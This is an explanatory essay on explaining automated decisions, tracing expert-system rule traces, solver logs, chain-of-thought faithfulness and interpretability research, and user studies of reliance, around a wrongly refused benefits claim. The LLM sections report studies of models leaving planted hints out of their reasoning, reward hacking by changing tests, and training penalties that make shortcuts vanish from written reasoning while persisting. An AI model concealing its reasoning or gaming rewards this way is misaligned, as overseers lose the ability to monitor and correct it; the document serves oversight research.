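A trace can show a correct rule without showing the reason for it. William Clancey expected MYCIN's rules, which were good enough for diagnosis, to be good enough for GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains why they weren't. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN's knowledge base did not contain this reason, so a student who kept typing WHY would move up towards the goal of choosing a treatment without ever seeing the reason for the rule.

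The reason for a rule matters most when somebody should break it. A doctor may have to prescribe tetracycline to a child despite the risk of discoloured teeth, because the infection might be fatal. A person who has only the rule can't tell whether breaking it risks a cosmetic problem or a death.

Leaving the reason out of the rule wasn't simply careless. Clancey found that when physicians were asked to defend rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. It is also hard to decide how much of the reason to record, because explaining how tetracycline affects teeth soon leads into chemical bonding. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already understand. Most people accept discoloured teeth as a reason and don't ask why anyone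 would want to avoid them.

R3 has the same gap. Suppose the regulation excludes students because grants cover their living costs, and exempts parents because the grants don't cover children. If the author of R3 had been required to write down these reasons, the missing exemption would have been much easier to notice.

### XPLAIN's attempt to restore the reasons

William Swartout argued that a program can give good advice without containing the reasons behind its instructions, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer used those reasons to write the program but did not include them in it.

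*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) uses the example of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of a heart drug that becomes poisonous not far above the useful dose. When a user asked why the original program needed the blood calcium level, it replied that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This answer gives the chain of goals, as in MYCIN, but no medical reason for checking calcium.

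XPLAIN, described more fully by Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, used a second program to write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. The writing program drew on two sources:

- A domain model held causal facts, for instance that low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, as can too much digitalis.
- Domain principles held general methods, for instance that if a finding causes a danger that the drug also causes, the dose should be lower in patients with that finding.

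The writing program started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it down into more specific goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating poisoning, it matched the principle against the facts, found that low potassium and high calcium both fitted, and generated a check for each. It kept the whole tree of goals, so when a user later asked why the advisor needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could trace that check back to the principle and causal facts behind it and state them in English.

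Having to state the reasons also exposed a mistake. The original advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. That did not fit the principle, so Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the kidneys' removal of the drug. The dose still needs adjusting, but by a different calculation.

This is fairly good evidence that recording reasons helps the people who build a system, although it is a single case. XPLAIN covered only major portions of the advisor. It also couldn't clear up confusion about terms. For example, one user wondered whether "stable" kidney function could include function that was stable but abnormal. People also still had to supply the facts and principles. If they had left the exemption out when describing the benefits regulation to such a system, it would have produced R3 again and given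 a persuasive reason for it.

### Strategy hidden in the order of rules

Tong classified "Why did the program not apply this rule?" as a question about control strategy, meaning how a program decides what to do next. In many rule systems, the strategy exists only as the order in which somebody wrote the rules.

Clancey's example is a MYCIN rule with five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The rule lists them all in the same form, but they serve different purposes. The first three set the context, and their order makes the program establish meningitis before it asks whether the meningitis is bacterial. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Only the last condition is the medical evidence that the rule is about. MYCIN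 had no record of these differences, so it couldn't explain them. It also tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, so it could ask about alcohol before steroids just because someone had entered the alcohol rule first.

Order can also change what a rule means. Suppose the office's engine stops at the first rule that settles a claim. A programmer could then put R4 at the top and shorten R2 to "a resident with low income is eligible". Every claimant would get the same decision as before. But a lawyer reading R2 on its own would conclude that the office pays students, because the exception now exists only in the order of the rules.

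One remedy is to write the strategy down separately. Clancey rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, in which general rules, such as considering common causes before unusual ones, control the use of the medical rules. Rebuilding it required many hours with the original authors to work out what each condition was for. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of the field, describes a more modest remedy. An earlier system of Southwick's announced each topic as it came up, for example that it was now trying to show that John was eligible for benefit and had two ways to do so. Without such announcements, users often faced a stream of apparently unrelated questions.

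### Traces that are too long to read

Ana's trace has only three lines. In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, Lacave and Diez (2004) consider MYCIN's explanations seriously flawed because it is very hard to extract a coherent argument from them when many rules are chained together.

Traces are long partly because they include bookkeeping steps. The original digitalis program's explanation of how it had handled one patient's myxedema listed four actions. Three only updated the program's internal lists. The fourth set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but no line stated plainly that the dose would go down. XPLAIN's builders could mark bookkeeping steps so that explanations for doctors omitted them.

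Other filters are riskier. Southwick describes one system that let users hide rules with high certainty, on the assumption that these were common knowledge. At the benefits office, that filter would hide R3 and R4, because both are stated as certain.

Another approach is to look for a shorter proof of the same conclusion. Alrabbaa and colleagues studied this problem for description logics, which are formal languages for defining categories and the relations between them. They found that deciding whether a proof exists below a given size is NP-complete, even if the reasoner has already collected all the usable steps and there are not too many of them. A fast general method is therefore very unlikely to exist. The task becomes much easier if an intermediate result is counted each time the proof uses it, or if the aim is to limit the proof's depth rather than its size. So it is often practical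 to find a reasonably compact proof even when finding the smallest one isn't. Only experiments with readers can show whether people find the compact version easier to follow.

### Solvers whose search nobody follows

A patient person could follow any of the traces above, but this is unrealistic with many modern solvers, which search for a solution instead of chaining rules towards a conclusion. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy a set of restrictions, such as a timetable in which no room is double-booked. A SAT solver does the same for statements that can only be true or false. An answer-set solver looks for whole sets of conclusions that fit a set of rules with negation as failure.

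A typical modern SAT solver guesses that a statement is true or false and works out the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new restriction that rules out the combination of guesses responsible, then goes back and guesses again. On a hard problem it may do this millions of times. Each new restriction follows logically from those in the original problem, so a complete log would be valid and faithful, but few of its entries would be recognizable to a person as reasons.

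Čyras and colleagues argue, with constraint and answer-set solvers in mind, that modern symbolic systems can hardly count as explainable "just by virtue of being symbolic". They grant that the techniques can be considered interpretable, but find their workings difficult to explain. They also speculate that symbolic reasoning is more immediately intelligible than machine learning, but their survey did not test this on users.

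Their main point seems right, and it applies to simple rule systems too. MYCIN's builders had to add the history tree and a way to translate rules into English, and Swartout had to add a causal model. But the symbolic form did give them exact material to work with. Anyone can remove R3 from Ana's knowledge base, run the engine again and see for certain whether the refusal depended on it.

The same kind of experiment works on a solver when no solution exists. The deletion algorithm, with "these restrictions contradict one another" as the conclusion, returns a minimal set of restrictions that can't all hold, and somebody can then decide which one to relax. (Many solvers can also output a proof that a second program checks, which is of more use to testers than to Ana.)

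Explaining a solution that the solver did find is harder. Suppose Ana appeals, and a constraint solver gives her a hearing in fourteen weeks. It is easy to check that the timetable breaks no restriction, but "fourteen weeks" has no formal justification if other timetables would also have satisfied the restrictions. The office can add the requirement that she be heard within four weeks and run the solver again. If that is impossible, a minimal set of conflicting restrictions might show that only one panel hears such cases and that it is fully booked. This would be a post-hoc explanation, since it doesn't describe the original search, but it would be correct and Ana could use it. If the second run succeeds, the restrictions did not require the longer wait, and the office should give her the earlier date.

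## How much of a learned reasoner's process can be seen?

The second office's language model leaves no derivation trace. An engineer could keep a complete and faithful log of every arithmetic operation behind Ana's refusal, but it would contain billions of multiplications and no mention of students or children. The two remaining ways to see the process are through the chain of thought, which is in ordinary language but may describe the process inaccurately, and through the network's internal activity, which is the process itself but consists of numbers.

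### Faithful, valid or useful

Suppose a clerk has written "probably not eligible" on Ana's file. The model's chain of thought states that she is a student, that the regulation excludes students, that no exemption applies, and that the office should therefore refuse.

This text would be valid if each step followed from the earlier steps and the information given. It is invalid because the regulation exempts students with children. It is also unfaithful if the clerk's note actually caused the refusal. In that case, the same text would be just as unfaithful for a childless student, even though every step would be valid. A monitor is a person or program that reads chains of thought to catch problems, and it can find a text useful even if the text is invalid or unfaithful. For example, a program could send a caseworker every file that records a child and whose chain of thought contains "no exemption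 applies". This would catch the error in Ana's case, whatever caused the refusal.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence that a chain of thought is faithful does not establish that a monitor can use it, or vice versa. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) want tests of reasoning to score faithfulness and validity as well as final answers, because a score for right answers does little to help engineers work out why a model fails.

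### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness is a larger version of the clerk's note example. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, it has left out something that affected the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave two models worked examples in which the right option was always "(A)". The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons for it. Hints like this lowered accuracy by up to 36%. Of 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

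Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

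Both sets of models are out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Even with newer models, the method can only detect influences that somebody thought to plant. A model that always mentioned the clerk's note might still leave out that it treats some postcodes differently. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, therefore separates faithfulness about planted hints from the faithfulness of reasoning in general.

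### Changing the text or the facts

Another approach is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut it off partway or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same when most of the text is missing, the missing part probably had little effect on it. They found that how much the answer depended on the chain of thought varied widely between tasks. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the text affected the result but perhaps not through its meaning.

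Researchers can also change the facts that the text names as decisive, rather than the text itself, which *Position* (2026) describes as checking a model's consistency with itself. If the model's stated reason for refusing Ana is that she is a student, a tester can resubmit the file without that fact. A second refusal would mean that the stated reason was at best incomplete. This test resembles the deletion test for justifications and needs no access to the model's internals. Its result is less certain, though, because a language model may also react to the file's wording, so the tester needs several wordings and repeated runs.

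*Lie to Me* cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared automatic metrics, including one that removes steps and traces the effect on the answer, with human judgments of whether each text was faithful. The metrics failed to detect unfaithful texts when the model's answer was wrong. This is a serious weakness because wrong answers, like Ana's, are the ones people most need to investigate.

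The human judgments are only a proxy for the truth, because the people who made them could not see the computation either. They were also easy to misread, because the benchmark's documentation conflicted with its data on what the four label codes meant. The researchers had to work out the correct meanings from the data.

### Checking each step

Validity is easier to measure if the problem has a known logical structure. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used artificial grade-school maths problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. In one, a manatee's organs are its salivary glands plus its ilea (parts of the intestine). The program rejects a step that adds the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of glands, even though both are 21 and the result is correct.

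The researchers trained small language models on problems of up to 15 operations, each with a correct and minimal solution. On problems of that size, nearly every right answer came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, which had 23 operations, the model got 58% right, and 31.6% of those right answers had invalid traces. Over half of the invalid traces contained no error of form or arithmetic, so a reader who only checked the sums would have accepted them. The true share of right answers with invalid traces may be somewhat higher, because the checker doesn't test whether a step should have added or multiplied.

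Other models in the study learned from damaged solutions. Shuffling the words in 10% of the solution sentences hardly changed accuracy, even on the hardest problems, although none of that model's traces passed the check. A model trained on problems paired with solutions to unrelated ones never produced a valid trace but still answered 82% of familiar-sized problems correctly, mostly short ones. On problems with 15 operations, its accuracy was about 20%, not far above the 15% it would get by always answering zero.

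So the text can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid derivation of it. Puduppully and colleagues caution that they did not measure faithfulness, and that an invalid trace doesn't prove the network did no useful reasoning internally. Their models were also tiny by current standards. But even under unusually favourable conditions, with clean training data and a fixed format, the traces became unreliable on problems harder than those in training. A benefits office is likely to see similar unreliability with unusual households.

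One reason is that training often rewards only the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained models on logic problems in which exactly one of several candidate conclusions follows from the facts, by a single known proof. A prover could compare a model's written steps with that proof. Training rewarded the choice of conclusion, not the proof, and as it continued the models learned to solve problems that needed deeper proofs. Their growing accuracy is good evidence that they found the right conclusions, but not that the steps they wrote were valid.

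For most ordinary text there is no known proof to compare with. Someone first has to translate the regulation and each written step into logic so that a prover can test whether the step follows, and that translation can lose an exemption just as the author of R3 did. (Hybrid reasoners that pass a chain of thought to a solver face the same difficulty.)

### Reading the text for signs of trouble

Despite the results on hints, monitors that read chains of thought can work well. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes using GPT-4o to watch a stronger language model, o3-mini, for reward hacking in programming tasks. Reward hacking means scoring well by a shortcut the task's designers did not intend, such as changing the tests instead of fixing the program. Reading o3-mini's chain of thought could be far more effective than looking only at its actions and outputs.

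This is compatible with the hint experiments because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, whereas a long plan can need more sequential steps than a network can do in a single pass through its layers. The model then has to write intermediate results and read them back. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Google DeepMind's alignment team, calls this the necessity argument and notes that the relevant information must be somewhere in the chain of thought, but people may not be able to understand it. So far they mostly can, because models learn from human writing and tend to reason in human language.

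A monitor can also fail because it doesn't know the subject well enough to use the evidence it has. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models judge another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. Although the jury was given the code, the chain of thought, the answer and a reference answer, it assigned the right grade in 42% of cases for the main model. Grading every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case the model had claimed that certain characters in a piece of text would make a program overrun its memory. All three jurors accepted this, but two human experts saw that it was wrong.

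A monitor's success can also be misleading. In the same paper, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint that appealed to authority. A simple rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence that reading the chain of thought had helped. The sensible measure is therefore how much a monitor outperforms a simple alternative on new cases.

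### A penalty on written reasoning

If a monitor can spot shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, developers may want to penalise them during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

The run was small and did not feed into any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But solution features that typically accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty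 could not affect the written reasoning, mentions stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in discussion.

This can happen without the model intending to hide anything. Training makes high-scoring texts more likely, and a text that omits the telltale words avoids the penalty whether or not the solution contains a shortcut. OpenAI had found the same pattern in its experiments, where a mild penalty improved behaviour but a stronger one produced shortcuts that the text no longer revealed. An engineer who counted only the mentions in Google's run would have reported a large improvement.

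### Following a computation through the network

The second window doesn't depend on what the model writes. Its raw material is activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading the units one by one is hopeless. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, gets around this in four steps:

1. Researchers train a replacement network that imitates the original but uses features, units that mostly respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9.
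2. They run a question through it and record which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others.
3. They remove the weak influences and group similar features, which leaves a diagram small enough to read.
4. They suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original network and check that the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at somewhere around 92, and the other worked out only that the last digit was 5, since 6 and 9 make 15. Combining their results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

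The school method is valid and gives 95, so checking its steps would not reveal that the model added the numbers differently. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions, while training shaped how it adds without anyone showing it a method. It gave this explanation after its answer, but the same researchers also traced a text written before an answer. They gave the model a problem with a cosine it couldn't work out and suggested a final answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate value that would lead to it, but its text presented that value as the result of a calculation.

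These are much better tests of faithfulness than planting a hint, because the researchers could see where the result came from. But the replacement network only approximates the original, and Anthropic reported that the diagram captured only a fraction of the computation. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours to analyze, and the method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic tried.

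Li and colleagues had the same trouble with other techniques. Seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the effect of their authority hints. There may still be a mechanism, with its computation spread thinly across the network. In their security study, simple classifiers could tell from the activations whether the model's text contained a given reasoning step. But classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the activations may have reflected only the model's processing of its own text. Interfering with the network gave better evidence. Removing one pattern of activity changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11.

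### Turning activations into text

Some tools translate activations directly into words. The oldest in common use is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described in 2020. It applies the network's final step, which normally produces a probability for each possible next word, to the activations from a middle layer. The result is a list of the words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. On a file like Ana's, an engineer might see "refuse" near the top of the list before the model has written any reasons.

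More recently, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. It could recover information that the other model had learned in training but that did not appear in the text that model was reading. An engineer could use such a tool to ask whether the activations behind Ana's refusal contain anything about a child.

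However, the reply would come from another learned reasoner, so it could be fluent and wrong, just like the paragraph of reasons. It is best treated as a lead, which the engineer would have to confirm by changing the relevant activity and seeing whether the refusal changes.

### Models that reason without readable text

A chain of thought is useful for seeing how a model reasons only as long as the model needs to write in order to reason. Newer models solve harder problems without writing out their steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

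Design changes could make even less of a model's reasoning visible. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the model uses a looped structure that saves computing power but leaves some reasoning steps outside natural language. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, which they thought might happen.

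*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful account of how to judge the transparency of designs like Google's DiffusionGemma. The model starts with a block of random tokens (words or pieces of words) and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token at a time. Between revisions it passes along the current tokens, which anyone can read, and a set of numerical vectors that can't be read directly.

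The researchers measured opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation that passes through nothing a person can interpret. DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model Google based it on, if the vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

To find out, the team used the logit lens to express each vector as a few likely tokens and discarded the rest of the information. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming, whether they kept the eight most probable tokens at each position or only those with a probability above 3%. With the 3% cut-off, most of the tokens were predictions of the final word in that position or a nearby one. The eight-token version included many that made no sense, mainly because one token often had almost all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

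Engels and colleagues use "variable transparency" to mean whether people can understand snapshots of the computation. They use "algorithmic transparency" to mean whether people can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model got from one to the next. DiffusionGemma does less well on algorithmic transparency because every token can change at every revision and later words can influence earlier ones. The model may therefore form a conclusion before the reasons that precede it in the text. A SAT solver's log poses a similar problem.

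DiffusionGemma was about as good as Gemma 4 for practical monitoring. This is reassuring only about DiffusionGemma, because the result depends on particular design choices, including a step that pulls the vectors towards the representations of actual words. The researchers warn that a model with a different design or training could be far more opaque.

### What each group gets from the two windows

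**End users** can check the facts in a chain of thought. If it contains the sentence "the applicant has no children", Ana can dispute that without knowing whether it affected the refusal. Finding no mistakes should reassure her much less, because the clerk's note might not appear in the text. She may also see only a summary, since developers don't always show the full text, and Li and colleagues warn that a summary can omit hesitations that would have given a reader reason to be careful. She can't use activations directly; at most, somebody else could examine them and report the result.

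**Domain experts** are well placed to judge validity. The benefits lawyer can read fifty chains of thought, notice that most of them omit the exemption for parents, and cite the clause. Reading them takes longer than reading R3 and reveals only what comes up in those fifty cases. A circuit diagram might show more, such as whether any feature related to children influences the decision. But researchers have to make the diagram and label its features first, and the lawyer can't easily tell a good label from a bad one.

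**System engineers** get the most from using both. At the second office, the line "no exemption applies" could come from an overlooked exemption, a misread file or a misunderstood clause. If a tool finds information about Ana's child in the activations, a misread file is less likely. Suppressing the influence of the clerk's note would show whether the note mattered. These tests require access to the network's weights, which an office that rents its model from a supplier usually doesn't have. Fixing an error is even harder than diagnosing it.

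**Testers** can plant hints, alter facts and run a monitor on thousands of cases without examining the network's internals. They should include harder cases than usual, since the maths experiments suggest that a right answer is a less reliable sign of valid steps on harder problems. Internal methods could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account, but they still cover too few cases to support a claim about the whole system. Findings about the chain of thought may also stop holding if the supplier trains the model further, because shortcuts can disappear from the text while the model keeps using them. Testers therefore have to repeat the tests with planted hints and altered facts on every new version.

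## Do explanations help end users judge an answer?

If the office explains its refusal to Ana, the explanation could make her more willing to accept it, help her understand how the office reached it, or help her judge whether she should accept it. Researchers call this last effect appropriate reliance. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers. Ana needs help judging the refusal because it is wrong, and she also needs to know what would change the result.

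These effects are easy to confuse. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* (Dhaliwal and Benbasat, 1996) lists learning, perceptions and decisions as separate things to measure. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice.

Explanations can lead users to respond correctly more often without making them better at spotting errors. Suppose an office decides 100 claims, 90 of them correctly. Without explanations, claimants accept 70% of the correct decisions and 70% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 80% of each. The number who respond correctly, by accepting a correct decision or rejecting a wrong one, rises from 66 to 74 because most of the decisions are correct. But eight people now accept a wrong decision, up from seven.

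Something similar may have happened in the AI advice experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% of people who saw no explanation overrode it, compared with 37.7% of those who saw one, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

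### Expert systems and the reasons behind rules

Early experiments on symbolic reasoners mostly measured whether users accepted the system's advice. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system. The system explained its output with a trace, an account of its strategy, or a "justification", which here means the reason behind a rule rather than a smallest set of facts and rules. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

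This fits Clancey's view that people want reasons, but it could be good or bad for Ana. If the office told her that it excludes students because grants cover their living costs, she might find the refusal more convincing, or she might object that her grant doesn't cover her child. We can't tell from the experiment which is more likely, because it measured changes in the auditors' attitudes towards the system, not whether they could catch its mistakes.

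Explanations can also influence experienced professionals. In a later experiment, 146 insolvency professionals used a working expert system on a complex task, and they followed its recommendation more often when explanations were available. The 82 junior staff made more use of explanations offered while they were entering information, while the 64 partners and managers made more use of explanations of the finished recommendation. The more of these explanations the partners and managers read, the more closely they followed the recommendation. Closer agreement is only an improvement if the recommendation is good.

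More encouraging evidence comes from *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat's review of studies of mainly rule-based and other knowledge-based systems. They concluded that suitably designed explanations improve users' performance and learning as well as their opinions of the system. They also found that people want explanations when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, or when they lack a particular piece of knowledge, but won't use them if doing so takes too much effort. This is a problem for commands like MYCIN's HOW, which explain only when asked. A student who knows that benefits offices generally exclude students sees no anomaly in being excluded, and so has little reason to ask.

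### The explanation effect

Explanations also raise people's confidence when no computer is involved. In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) gave 130 people five claims, such as that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. Half the participants also read a short explanation of each claim. The one for the Black Death was that people stayed at home and the rich fled to the country. Average confidence was 58.9 out of 100 without the explanations and 70.0 with them. The Black Death explanation describes how quarantines could have ended the plague but gives no evidence that they did.

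In a second experiment, with 52 people, a character in a dialogue made the claims. Explaining a claim raised the character's perceived reliability from 45 to 58. In a statistical analysis, this rise accounted for about 90% of the gain in confidence. In a further experiment, an explanation made more difference when the speaker was unreliable to begin with.

It makes sense to trust a person more when they can explain themselves, because the ability to give a detailed explanation is often a sign of knowledge. It is a much weaker sign in a language model, which can produce a fluent argument for almost anything.

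Explaining something has a similar effect on the person who explains it. The review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) found that people who explain a possibility become more confident that it is true, and argued that this is because they temporarily assume it is true and neglect the alternatives. A caseworker who has to write up the reasons for a computer's refusal could therefore become more confident that the refusal is correct.

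### When people can see everything

Explanations may mislead people only when they leave out how the system really works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested nearly the opposite case. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula that a computer had fitted to past sales. Some saw only the formula's prediction, while others also saw the formula itself, which in its simplest version added a constant to $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The predictions were the same for everyone, so only the display could explain any difference between the groups.

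People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though people would have done better on average by adopting them.

One test case was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high because it didn't account for the odd combination. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from how unusual the apartment was, or that working out the formula's prediction had anchored them to a high price.

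The last two experiments support some version of this. In the third, people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula then did no harm. In the fourth, seeing the formula did harm again, except when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual.

This is direct evidence that a system isn't necessarily transparent to users just because they can trace its answers. The formula was short, faithful and completely visible, but it didn't help people catch a large error. It did help the researchers, who saw how much weight it gave to bathrooms and used that to design apartments on which it would fail. So the same display was useful to people acting as testers and slightly harmful to those acting as end users. The experiments covered one kind of model and one task, and R3 is easier to read than a regression formula, so the harm may not carry over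 to Ana.

Longer calculations are also harder for people to follow. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the output of models usually considered interpretable, and then to say how it would change if an input changed. Accuracy on these tasks fell as the number of operations grew. The second task matters for Ana because she wants to know what would change her result. Even if she had a perfect trace, it would be better for the program to run the altered case and give her the answer.

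### Reasons written by language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people twelve difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers got explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

Without an explanation, people agreed with 67.2% of right answers and 78.2% of wrong ones. They agreed more with wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement to 78.2% for right answers and 82.8% for wrong ones. With explanations, the share of people who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer also fell, from 65% to 28%.

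Seeing an AI's reasoning can make people more likely to agree with it, even when they have important information that it lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had crucial information, called personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. They still agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, and in 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning raised agreement almost as much. Ana also has information the AI lacks whenever her file is wrong about her household.

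The effect isn't universal. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), which tested AI advice about health claims, advice with bad explanations changed people's beliefs no more than advice with none, and the advice itself mattered more than the quality of the reasons. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that text explanations persuaded people without AI experience to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 76.7% of the time, compared with 51.1% for people with experience. But the inexperienced group also switched 73.3% of the time when the AI was wrong.

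In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered questions about how far to trust someone or something. Explanations from a language model improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But as the results for the 100 claims showed, accuracy can improve just because people agree more with a system that is usually right.

### The errors that readers miss

Ana's case depends on an omission, and omissions seem to be the hardest errors to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about a moral scenario, with a chain of reasoning that sometimes contained a planted error, and asked whether the reasoning had a factual or logical error. People reported one in 69% of chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound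 chains, so some of the reports in that 39% were probably guesses.

Confident wording made people less likely to spot errors. People's trust correlated strongly with their agreement with the verdict (0.82), and those who agreed more tended to find fewer errors. Moral questions are an extreme case, because readers often have an opinion before they see any reasons. Ana has a motive to disagree, but she may not know that the regulation has an exemption, and neither the first office's trace nor a paragraph that omits the exemption would contain a contradiction for her to notice.

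Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation when readers couldn't easily check the answer. They gave 125 high-school graduates very hard science and maths problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Each person saw only one kind of explanation and earned a bonus for judging answers correctly.

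| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so on this measure it did as well as the two-sided explanation. The researchers conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that chains of thought persuade people without informing them, but their figures don't support the second claim.

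People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw the two-sided explanation, which matters more to someone in Ana's position. But each row is based on only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to how the AI had reached its answer and to whether the answer was right. They rated 83% of the one-sided explanations as helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the actual chains of thought, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

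### Logical traces against written reasons

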